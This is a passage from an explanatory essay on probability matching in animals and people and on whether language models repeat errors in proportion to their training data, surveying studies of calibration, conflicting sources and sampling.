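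The third experiment tested twenty baboons, which could visit touchscreens whenever they liked. A correct choice earned a pellet of dry wheat, and a wrong one led to a green screen and a three-second wait. Each baboon made 2,400 choices per condition. The baboons tried both options at first but had switched to maximizing by the second block of 240 trials. In the last block, all of them maximized, whether there were two shapes or three.

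In the fourth experiment, 13 of these baboons were tested with the correction procedure, under which a wrong choice meant only an extra touch. Only two still maximized, while most of the others settled on one side of the screen and touched whatever shape appeared there, so their choices of shape looked random. Saldana and colleagues conclude that maximizing takes some effort for a baboon, though less than matching takes for a person.

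The difference between the species is less certain than the baboons' perfect record suggests. When Saldana and colleagues compared people and baboons over the same number of trials, the test of whether people in particular do worse with two shapes gave a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A related test of how the gap grew over time gave a clearer result, with a p-value of 0.006. The instructions asked people to think about one trial at a time, which makes maximizing more likely, so other wordings might produce more matching than the table shows.

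Older studies found that monkeys, rats and young children often maximize, while pigeons, fish and cockroaches match. Baboons presumably don't calculate expected rewards, so maximizing can't always come from reasoning about probabilities. Koehler and James suggest that simple conditioning is enough, because choosing the more probable option is rewarded more often and the animal learns to repeat it.

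### Looking for a pattern

Perhaps people match because they don't believe the sequence is random. Someone who suspects a hidden rule has to predict red some of the time to test it, and a correct rule would predict red on 30% of trials, because that is how often red occurs. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) argue for this view in *The smart potential behind probability matching*. In their experiment, the sequence was random in the first half and had a real pattern in the second, and people who had matched in the first half were better at exploiting the pattern. Another team made a sequence switch between outcomes more often, which made it look more random but actually made it less so, and people maximized more. The effect of a third shape also fits this explanation, because patterns are harder to find among three options.

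In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) tested whether people match probabilities because they are looking for patterns. They told 120 students that a computer had drawn 40 marbles from a bag, 30 of one color and 10 of the other. Half of the students saw the marbles one at a time and half saw only the totals. The students then bet on 20 more draws at 50 cents each. Again, half guessed one marble at a time, while the others stated only how many times they would guess each color. Students who saw only totals and gave only totals had no sequence to search and no way to use a pattern.

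Neither change had a detectable effect on matching. Of the 102 students analyzed, 46 exactly matched their own estimates of the proportions and 14 maximized. In a second study, where students learned the full contents of the bag, 46 of 121 matched and 11 maximized. More than half of those matchers were in the group that had only totals at both stages.

The pattern-search explanation also has a logical gap. Koehler and James point out that someone could keep predicting green while watching for a pattern, and would earn more in the meantime.

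In *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017) fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults in a 70/30 task. They estimated that 85% of the participants searched for patterns, but that this reduced performance by only 6%. They estimated that exploration, which means trying other options to learn about them, reduced performance by 19%, and that recency, which means giving too much weight to the latest outcomes, reduced it by 13%. These figures depend on the model being a good description of what people do.

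Relying on recent outcomes can produce probability matching without any knowledge of the probabilities. If green comes up 70% of the time, someone who always predicts the last color will also predict green 70% of the time. If they predict the majority color of the last three outcomes, they will predict green 78% of the time, which is over-matching.

### A quick intuition

Koehler and James think people match because it is the first strategy that comes to mind. If a die has seven green faces and three red ones, most people immediately expect about seven greens in ten rolls. That expectation is correct, but people then use it to answer a different question, what to bet on each roll.

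If this is correct, people should do better once they think about the alternatives, and often they do. In the first marble study, 18 of the 46 matchers later ranked maximizing above matching when they saw the two strategies described side by side, while only one of the 14 maximizers switched the other way. In another experiment, students who compared the strategies before playing were more likely to maximize. Kogler and Kühberger had people guess the colors of cards in sealed envelopes. When they presented this as a lottery, 15% of people maximized, compared with 43% when they presented it as a test of statistical ability and advised people to reconsider their first answers.

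In *Banking on a Bad Bet*, James and Koehler tested how expectations about a whole sequence affect probability matching. Some people played one game of chance ten times, while others played ten different games once each, and the odds were 70/30 in every game. Of those who repeated one game, 38% matched and 44% maximized, compared with 3% and 70% of those who played ten different games. The mathematics is identical, but "seven out of ten" comes to mind much less easily when the ten games are all different.

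People who score well on puzzles with tempting wrong answers maximize more often, and Voss (2024) found the same for people who are good with numbers.

The main evidence against this explanation comes from experiments that distract people with a second task. If matching is the intuitive, low-effort response, it seems that distracted people should match more, but none of three studies found this. One found that they matched less, another found no difference, and a later preregistered attempt to replicate the decrease failed. Koehler and James reply that matching may be easy to think of but tiring to carry out, since people have to track how often they have guessed each color. They add that nobody has tested this directly.

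The two kinds of explanation probably apply to different experiments. Feher da Silva and colleagues note that most of the evidence for the intuition comes from tasks that describe the odds and give no feedback after each guess. Recency and exploration can matter only when people learn from outcomes as they go. People's rate of maximizing also varied across these studies. It was 9% in the second marble study and 70% with ten different games.

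### A world that changes

Outside the laboratory, the best option may change over time, and someone who never tries the alternative may not notice. Probability matching could be a useful habit that people carry over into experiments where the probabilities stay fixed.

Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, played short bursts of noise and showed flashes of light, sometimes from the same place and sometimes from different places, and asked people to point to both. To do this well, a person has to judge whether the sound and the light had the same source. Of 110 people whose responses clearly fit one model best, 82 seemed to choose "same source" or "different sources" in proportion to the probability of each, while only 10 consistently chose the more probable one. The paper suggests that people may match probabilities partly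 because doing so helps in a changing environment. The experiment's environment did not change, so the results show that matching extends to perception but don't show why.

The argument also has an evolutionary version. Suppose one nesting site is safe in 70% of years and another is safe in the other 30%. If every animal in a population picks the first site, they all die the first year it is unsafe, whereas a population that splits between the sites survives. In *To maximize or randomize*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) paid people to guess lottery outcomes and found that how much people randomized depended on the payoffs, as models of this kind predict. Saldana and colleagues object that a wrong guess in an ordinary prediction task carries no risk of wiping out a population. They also point out that the argument doesn't explain why children and monkeys maximize, or why adults do so more often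 with three options.

### Answering from a few mental samples

*One and Done* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) connects matching with a broader pattern in human judgment. In one study, people were told that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and asked to predict its total baking time. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction from real baking times, but individual answers varied widely, and their spread resembled the distribution of real baking times. The share of people who gave each answer roughly matched its posterior probability, which is its probability given that the cake had already baked for 45 minutes.

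In another study, people sorted objects into two categories after seeing examples. On average, their answers agreed almost perfectly with a model that weighted every possible sorting rule by its posterior probability. But each person seemed to use only one or a few rules, with more people using the more probable rules. Vul and colleagues propose that the mind draws a few samples from the posterior distribution and acts on them, which amounts to probability matching when it draws only one.

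Answers could also vary across people because people believe different things. Someone who has baked only three cakes may be giving their best guess. To distinguish this from sampling, researchers have to ask the same person more than once. Two guesses by one person have partly independent errors, and the guesses become less alike as more time passes between them. This suggests that sampling explains at least part of the variation.

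It may seem irrational to go by one sample when the mind could draw more. Vul and colleagues answer with a calculation. Suppose there are two options, and the better one is correct with probability *p*. A person draws *k* samples and picks the option that most of them favor. If *q* is the probability that this is the better option, the person is right with probability

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

For *k* = 1, *q* equals *p*, so accuracy is 58% when *p* is 0.7. For *k* = 3 with the same *p*, *q* rises to 0.784. The table below shows the accuracies calculated from the formula, and its last column averages them over all values of *p* between 0.5 and 1.

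| Samples | Accuracy when *p* = 0.7 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a random guess) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 63% | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 75% |

On average, the first sample provides two thirds of the total possible gain from sampling. In the 70/30 task it provides a smaller share, only 8 of the 20 available points.

Samples also take time. Suppose a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, answering takes one second and each sample takes a fifth of a second. With one sample per question, the average gain is a third of a point every 1.2 seconds, or 0.28 points per second. With three samples it is 0.4 points every 1.6 seconds, or 0.25 per second, and with five it falls to 0.21, so taking one sample per question earns the most points over time. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is the best policy under this scoring whenever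 an answer takes less than about ten times as long as a sample. More flexible rules, such as stopping once one option is far enough ahead, lead to similarly small numbers of samples. With up to 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of sampling times, although the ideal number rises faster as sampling gets quicker.

They guess that the ratio in real experiments is near ten, since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds. They admit that this is speculation. The uncertainty matters because a second or third sample starts to be worth the time at a ratio of about ten.

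If people avoid drawing more samples than they need, they should draw more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this with 25 of the studies in Vulkan's survey. For each study, they calculated how many cents a person would gain per choice by maximizing instead of matching, and estimated the number of samples from how far people's choices went beyond matching. The gain and the number of samples were correlated at 0.61, but the studies differed in many other ways, so this only suggests that stakes matter. They also say that sampling doesn't seem to describe simple sensory and movement tasks, where people often come close to the ideal, and that relying on one sample is dangerous when a rare outcome would be a disaster.

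Sampling doesn't explain the exact matching in the marble experiments well. If someone sampled each of 20 guesses separately, with a 75% chance of green, they would guess green exactly 15 times only about one time in five. In the first marble study, 45% of students matched their own estimate exactly. Some may have adjusted the estimate afterward to fit their guesses, but many seem to have decided in advance how many times to guess green.

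### How far the comparison with language models goes

A student who knows that a bag is three-quarters green and still bets on red has the information to do better. So does a model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% and sometimes produces "Sydney". More accurate probabilities would not fix either error, because the problem is how each chooses an answer.

Probability matching has different causes in people and language models, however. People match because of a habit, a mistaken strategy or a limit on how much they can think. A language model's answers vary because of a decoding setting, which a company could change without retraining the model. A model also normally has no access to its other conversations, so it can't coordinate its answers to say "Sydney" in three out of ten. Explanations such as pattern search could apply only within one conversation, for example in a bandit task,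 where a model chooses repeatedly between options and sees the reward from each choice.

The argument that thinking takes time applies only partly to language models. For a one-token answer, the software has already computed every probability, so taking the top token takes no more computation than drawing one at random. But when a longer answer can be worded in many ways, finding the most probable answer may require drawing several responses and choosing the most common answer among them. That takes extra computation, so the diminishing returns in the table become relevant.

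The biggest difference is that the correct guess about a marble changes from draw to draw, while the correct answer to a factual question stays the same. A bet on the rarer color therefore sometimes wins, and even the best strategy sometimes loses. But a model is wrong whenever it says that Australia's capital is Sydney.

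## Models trained on data with a known share of errors

Researchers can test whether a model repeats errors at the rate found in its data by adding a known share of errors to the data and counting the errors in the model's output. Models partly filter out mistakes that vary from one text to the next, but they usually repeat a mistake that always takes the same form about as often as it appears in the data.

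### Mislabeled cats

An early example comes from image recognition. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They replaced the categories with two labels, "animal" and "object", and labeled 30% of the cats "object". All other labels were correct, so 3% of the 50,000 training labels were wrong. They then trained a neural network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

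On new photographs, the network labeled about 30% of the cats as objects, while the other animals were largely unaffected. The training labels had never identified which animals were cats. The result resembles probability matching, although the network always gives its top-scoring label instead of sampling. The best label for every cat was "animal", because 70% of the training cats had that label.

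In another version of the experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled items from one of the ten categories as a second category, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 100%. The network's rate of making the same error rose roughly in step with that probability. A network that always chose the most likely label would have made no such errors until the probability passed 50%, and would then have made them every time.

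Nakkiran and Bansal describe the network as close to an optimal sampler. It always gives the same photograph the same label, but across many cat photographs its labels look like random draws from the training frequencies. They suspect that such networks work locally, much like Cover and Hart's nearest-neighbor rule, and label a cat "object" if it resembles mislabeled cats. Log loss can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in decision trees and other methods that don't train with a proper scoring rule.

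If the errors depend on which training images happened to be wrong, classifiers trained on different samples should disagree about the same picture. Nakkiran and Bansal tested this on handwritten digits, labeling 40% of the zeros as ones and training 100 classifiers on separately drawn samples. For an average test picture, the share of classifiers that chose each label was within about 4 percentage points of that label's frequency among training images of the same digit. A majority vote would therefore label nearly every zero correctly. Groups of classifiers that vote do come much closer than single classifiers to always choosing the most common label. The same principle may explain how chess models trained on weak players' games can outplay those players.

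All of this depends on training until the network fits every wrong label. Early in training, the network reproduces few of the wrong labels on training images or new ones. As training continues, it fits more of them and makes more of the same errors on new images. Stopping early therefore gives a more accurate classifier, as does regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions.

Developers usually show a language model most of its text only about once. This gives the model little chance to memorize which particular texts were wrong, so it may behave more like the network whose training was stopped early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows how much the amount of data can matter. In its experiment, a small network learned from labels produced by a weaker one. With 75 examples, it fitted all the labels and was hardly more accurate than the weaker network. With the largest of three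 training sets, it became almost perfect on new cases without fitting the wrong labels, but further training then made it worse.

However, a language model that samples its answers can repeat errors at the rate found in its data without memorizing anything, because log loss rewards it for learning how often each answer appears. We therefore can't tell from the photographs what a language model will do.

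### Correct and wrong solutions side by side

Krestnikov tested language models directly. The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so the base rate of error is 50%. There are two versions of the corpus:

- **Random errors.** One step has a plausible but wrong result, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. The error differs unpredictably from problem to problem.
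- **One false rule.** Every wrong solution to a given type of problem makes the same mistake, such as multiplying out a(b + c) as ab + c.

For each problem, Krestnikov calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers all the possible wrong solutions, 12 per problem on average for random errors, and exact matching would score 50%.

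Tests usually compare the correct solution with a single wrong one, which makes models look much better than they are. If half the solutions in the training data are wrong, a model that matches this error rate exactly but can't predict which of 12 errors will appear gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error about 4%. The correct solution is therefore more probable than the wrong one in every comparison.

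The table lists the results by number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its last column covers only problems where the correct and wrong solutions have the same length, because models tend to assign higher probability to shorter texts.

| Parameters | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Random errors: correct solution beats a single wrong one | One false rule: share of the correct solution |
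|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

When the errors are random, the model with 86 million parameters gives the correct solution 59% of the probability, 9 points more than its frequency in the data. The single comparison suggests an advantage of 37 points. When the errors follow one false rule, the correct solution gets about half of the probability, as expected if the model matches the frequencies in its data.

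Small models give some probability to wrong solutions that are absent from their training data, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they prefer errors. After training on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%, when a perfect model would have scored 100%.

A second corpus, in which each problem comes with either a correct or a wrong solution, gave nearly the same results at 86 million parameters, with 59.4% for random errors and 50.1% for the false rule. On this corpus, the advantage over random errors appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

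Even 59% is far from maximizing, since a model that sampled from these solutions would be wrong 41% of the time. It is also above the 50% that ideal pretraining would produce, and nobody has shown why. The measure may contribute, because it leaves out wrong solutions that the program could never produce. A model that hasn't fully learned what the errors look like might assign some probability to those solutions, which would raise the score without making the correct solution more probable. Krestnikov acknowledges that the runs without errors don't rule out a bias in models trained on contradictions.

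### When most solutions are wrong

Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on data with two or four random errors for every correct solution. This comes close to testing the original question of whether the share of false answers rises with the share of false texts.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share of errors in the data | Share of the probability on errors | Same, for solutions of equal length |
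|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43.7% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| 4 | 80% | 63.9% | 68.6% |

The share of errors rises, but it stays below the share in the data. The first row differs a little from the 59% result because it uses a broader set of problems. Each row is based on only two training runs, and Krestnikov concludes only that the advantage of correct solutions doesn't shrink as errors become more common.

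With four errors per problem, a model that sampled its answers would still usually be wrong, but choosing the most probable solution could do much better. If the four errors are all different, a model that exactly matched the data would give each of the five solutions a probability of 20%. The measured probabilities average 36% for the correct solution and 64% for all the wrong ones together, so the correct solution will often be the most probable.

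Krestnikov also varied how often a single false rule appeared in the training data, using the smallest models. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one on 72% of problems. At 80%, this rose to 90%. These figures don't show how the models divided probability between the two solutions, and a model that matched the training frequencies exactly would favor the more common solution every time. The evidence that models reproduce consistent errors at close to their actual rate therefore comes from the corpora with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

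### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors and a single false rule differ in how many forms the error can take and in whether a model can predict it. Krestnikov tried to separate these differences by keeping the set of possible errors fixed and changing the rule that selects one. In the easiest version, the wrong solution adds one of ten fixed amounts to a correct product, and the last digit of one number in the problem determines which amount. A model can learn this rule. Harder versions use the sum of two or three digits, and another uses a rule that none of the models learned.

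| How the corpus picks the error | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a rule the models can't learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| No errors in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The correct solution loses its advantage when the model can predict the error, so predictability seems to matter. The scores below 50% are harder to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the error that the rule picks. The rest of the shortfall came from other wrong solutions, so these models may have learned the arithmetic less well. The corpora also contained different problems, which makes the comparison less exact.

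These runs help answer the objection about repeated training. The models trained on the original corpus saw each text many times, while the models in these runs saw less than half of their data and were tested on new problems. They still gave correct solutions a small advantage over random errors. The model's design may also matter. A 413-million-parameter model with the older GPT-2 design scored only 51.2% against random errors, while a model of similar size with the newer Qwen3 design scored 56.8%.

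### What greedy decoding removes

With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of 500 test problems, and those trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. The gap was between 10 and 17 percentage points at every model size. None of the models solved any multi-step arithmetic problems. On the other three types of problem, the averages work out to about 70% for random errors and 47% for the false rule.

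The 47% is about what we would expect when two solutions are equally common and the top choice between them is almost arbitrary. The 70% arises partly because random errors are spread over many different wrong solutions, so the correct solution can be the most probable one even if it has only half of the total. Greedy decoding can therefore remove many scattered errors even if the model is no more likely to give an answer because it is true, but it can't do this for an error that always takes the same form.

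### Withdrawn claims and an exception

Krestnikov began with the idea that training a model on log loss is a form of compression. Correct solutions follow from a short set of rules, while a model has to store random errors one by one, so it might favor correct solutions because they take fewer bits to encode. If so, it should also filter out complicated false rules more strongly than simple ones.

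An early version of the paper seemed to confirm this, but the correct solution only appeared to do better because the errors were divided into more forms. When the wrong solutions followed two false rules instead of one, the correct solution won 79% of single comparisons instead of 47%, and with ten rules it won 90%. Its share of the probability, however, was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

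Another experiment used one false rule and varied its number of constants from 1 to 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%, although it was predicted to rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that models filter out complicated false systems more strongly than simple ones, and also the claims that correct solutions lose to consistent errors and that the preference for correct solutions appears at every model size.

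The 55.6% result is an exception to the main pattern. It comes from a single, simple false rule, which should have left the correct solution with 50%. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. Models may therefore repeat some consistent errors less often than those errors appear in their training data.

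### Other kinds of text and training

A test on Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result for consistent errors. When names in the training text were replaced systematically, such as every "France" with "Japan", models preferred the original paragraph to the altered one in only 46–49% of pairs. The test couldn't measure random replacements, because a paragraph has too many possible wrong versions. Krestnikov is the sole author of this work, which mostly concerns mathematics and uses models far smaller than commercial ones.

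*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) provides some independent support. It trained small models on problems with long numbers, and they still performed well when up to 80% of the training answers were random. For the same share of wrong answers, those generated by an earlier version of the model did more harm than random ones, presumably because a model's own mistakes tend to follow a pattern.

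Errors can do more harm in fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on different shares of incorrect data and found that accuracy and safety fell sharply when only 10% of the data was incorrect. Dangerous answers became more common, especially when the errors were subtle. A model may therefore learn more from false examples than the particular errors they contain.

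Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied conflicting facts in pretrained models. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as where the person went to university. They trained one copy of a model on all the biographies and another on a set without the contradictions, then followed each model's prediction through its layers, the successive stages of its computation.

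In GPT-2 XL, both copies became steadily more certain until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the entropy of the conflict-free copy kept falling toward 0, which means certainty about one answer, while the other copy's entropy rose toward 1. If the unit is bits, 1 is the entropy of an even split between two answers, which is what matching would predict for two contradictory biographies. These figures are averages, so the split may not have been even for each person. Three other models showed the same pattern of late uncertainty.

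### False statements that come together

The Canberra example assumes that a false text is equally likely to appear anywhere. In practice, a document that contains one false statement is more likely to contain another. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues looked at news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false (*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, 2025). About 2% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if errors were independent.

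They then built an artificial language in which every text makes two statements, each linking a subject to an attribute, as in "The capital city of France: Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. A model that ignores the first statement minimizes its loss by giving the correct second attribute a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

where |A| is the number of possible attributes. If ρ is 80% and there are 512 attributes, this is just over 80%, so the model matches the frequency in its data.

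A model can lower its loss by checking whether the first statement is true. If it is, the text is almost certainly one of the accurate ones, and the model should give the correct second attribute a probability above 99.9%. If it is false, that probability should be only about 0.2%. The average over all texts is still 80%. Telling the two kinds of text apart lowers the loss most when half of the texts are false.

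Ravfogel and colleagues found that small models first memorized the individual facts, and only later began to represent whether the preceding statement was true and to adjust their confidence. A model can therefore match the overall error rate in its data while making very few errors after accurate text and many after inaccurate text. But in this artificial language, the true attribute is always the most frequent one for its subject, so these experiments don't show that a model can reject a falsehood that most of its sources repeat.

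### Learning which sources to trust

To reject a common falsehood, a model needs some reason to give the less common answer more weight, perhaps that its sources have been right about other things. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested this with GPT-3 and two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions without a source. These agreed with TechNews in a set share of cases and with BusinessNews in the rest. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

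| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | How often the model agreed with TechNews about the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Both sources described every chatbot, so the model had to use their records on other chatbots and couldn't just count claims about the one in question. At 75% reliability, agreeing with TechNews 92% of the time is closer to maximizing than to matching. But the model's underlying probabilities can't be inferred from this figure, because a model that assigned the TechNews version a 75% probability and always output its top choice would also agree with TechNews nearly every time.

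A source's past accuracy can also affect how much a model later learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that assigned aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement carried one of two random strings to mark its source. Statements from one source always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements from the other never did.

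In a second round of training, the model saw new statements with both strings, but no questions or answers that could reveal which statements were right. It still relied more on statements with the string that had previously marked reliable ones. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs. It was stronger when the strings predicted reliability better, and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. But in one test, the model learned even more from statements with a string it had never seen, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain.

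Real documents are seldom labeled for reliability, so models must rely on indirect signs. According to Pham and colleagues, *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting claims prefer formal, well-written text with few spelling errors. This preference probably helps when careful writers are also better informed, but it would lead a model to favor a falsehood in a polished article over a correction in a hasty forum post.

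In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models prompts containing conflicting information from different kinds of sources. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. The experiment didn't involve training, so it shows how models use sources in a prompt, which may differ from how they learn from sources during pretraining.

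Developers can supply information about reliability when they know who produced each example. *REALM* (2026) notes that ordinary fine-tuning ignores who labeled the data, so a model learns from careless labelers' mistakes as well as from good labelers' work. Its method assigns each person an expertise level, the probability that their label is correct. When one expert labels a fact correctly and two careless labelers get it wrong, the three labels need not count equally. This approach is harder to apply to pretraining because web text rarely comes with such complete records of who wrote it.

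## What released models do when asked the same question many times

Researchers can rarely compare a released model's answers with the errors in its training data, because companies publish little about that data. But they can ask the model the same question many times and check whether the answers it gives more often are also right more often. In base models, how often an answer appears mostly matches how likely it is to be right. After post-training, models tend to repeat one answer more often than its likelihood of being right justifies.

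### Base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1, after a prompt with five worked examples, and grouped the responses by meaning. They took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 responses named Canberra, even in different words, the confidence would be 70%.

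Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated in almost every case. This included models with under a billion parameters, and calibration didn't depend on how many questions a model got right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already found good calibration on multiple-choice questions, where each option is a single token. The newer result is more surprising because pretraining never adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

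Nakkiran and colleagues trace this calibration to log loss. Suppose a model gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every string that expresses that answer would reduce the loss, and training should already have made such a simple improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture that training does make these improvements, and support this with partial proofs and the experiments.

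This explanation applies only when the model can predict which answer it will end up giving, because otherwise it can't adjust that answer's probability from the first token on. It can make this prediction for a capital city but usually not for a long calculation. When base models reasoned step by step on math problems, they did become badly calibrated, specifically underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 responses gave a different answer.

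### The model's uncertainty and its sources' errors

A calibrated base model sampled at temperature 1 matches probabilities in the strict sense. An answer with a probability of 70% appears in 70% of responses, and across many questions, such answers are correct 70% of the time. Someone who reads one sampled response will therefore get a correct answer less often than someone who always gets the model's most probable answer.

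However, the 70% describes the model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how many of its sources are wrong. A model might give the correct name of a provincial capital only 70% probability because the name appeared only twice in its training data, even if every text that mentions the capital names it correctly. It might also do so because 30% of the texts are wrong, and fifty responses would look the same in both cases.

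Good calibration is somewhat hard to reconcile with simple copying of errors. If 70% of texts gave the right answer to each question in a test, a model that reproduced those shares would look underconfident, because it would give its top answer a 70% probability and that answer would always be right. Base models that answer directly don't show this pattern. One possible reason is that the false answer is more common on some of the questions. The prompt may also matter, since five quiz questions with their answers look like part of an answer key, and answer keys contain fewer mistakes than the web as a whole.

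The theory also applies only to questions whose correct answers resemble the text the model learned to predict, so it doesn't imply that the model will be calibrated on a question where most writers repeat a myth.

### After post-training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. It used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and measured the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D instead of sampling repeated answers. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched the share of answers that were correct. After post-training, the match was significantly worse.

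Nakkiran and colleagues found the same tendency in many post-trained models, mostly as overconfidence. Three versions of one Mistral model help to show which training step is responsible. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were both fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on pairs of better and worse responses was significantly miscalibrated. Only that last step replaces log loss with an objective that is not a proper scoring rule.

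Some post-trained models come close to calibration anyway. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It is a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They asked OpenAI models the same question 100 times at temperature 1 and recorded the most frequent answer. In every model they tested this way, more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. Despite this, o1-preview got 48% of the questions wrong and 43% right in ordinary testing.

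GPT-4o was less well calibrated than o1-preview, but this may be partly because of how the questions were chosen. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, and most of those responses came from versions of GPT-4. This selects for questions that the GPT-4 family tends to get wrong. They also grouped answers by comparing strings, so two wordings of the same answer could count as different.

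*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models the same graduate economics problems in five waves. In the condition with no explanation or altered wording, 55% of responses were correct, and a model changed its answer to a problem an average of only 0.7 times. If each response had an independent 55% chance of being right, and each problem had only one tempting wrong answer, we would expect about two changes. The models must therefore have repeated many of their errors on the same problems. Accuracy on individual problems ranged from 0.3% to 99%.

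A model can also be wrong more consistently than random guessing would be. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models, over many sessions, to match three answers to their authors. Claude Fable 5 got all three right in 33 of 36 sessions. Three of the others reported high confidence but averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct matches, when random matching would average 1. One model got everything wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, when chance would produce 14. The test had only three items, so it is weak evidence of how common this is, but it clearly shows a model settling on a wrong answer.

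Long reasoning works against this kind of stability. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, drew at least 30 responses per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If the correct option is C and the model answers B all 30 times, all of the error is bias. If its answers are scattered over several options, much of the error is variance. The share of error due to variance rose as the reasoning got longer on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions.

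Harder questions need longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared responses to the same question. Those with longer than usual reasoning were considerably less consistent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were, if anything, more scattered. Some of the variation on the multiple-choice tests came from the prompts, because each sample used a different set of worked examples.

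### Asked to choose at random

Researchers have also stated the probabilities in the prompt and asked models for answers in those proportions. In the simplest version, Yang and Zhang (2025, *Failure to Mix*) asked for a "1" with probability p and a "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a "1" 45% of the time, it gave one in 2% of calls. When they asked for a "1" just above 50% of the time, it gave one nearly every time. Seven other models showed the same jump.

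Raising the temperature to 2, the highest setting available, had almost no effect on Gemini. This is probably because the model's reasoning ends by naming an answer, which makes the last token nearly certain. If the odds in favor of a token are 10,000 to 1 at temperature 1, they are still 100 to 1 at temperature 2.

The models' preferences for particular words affected their answers only when the requested probabilities were equal. At 50%, Gemini chose "sun" more often than "moon" and "human" more often than "alien", and it tended to choose whichever word came first. When Yang and Zhang requested the preferred word 49% of the time, it never appeared, even when it came first.

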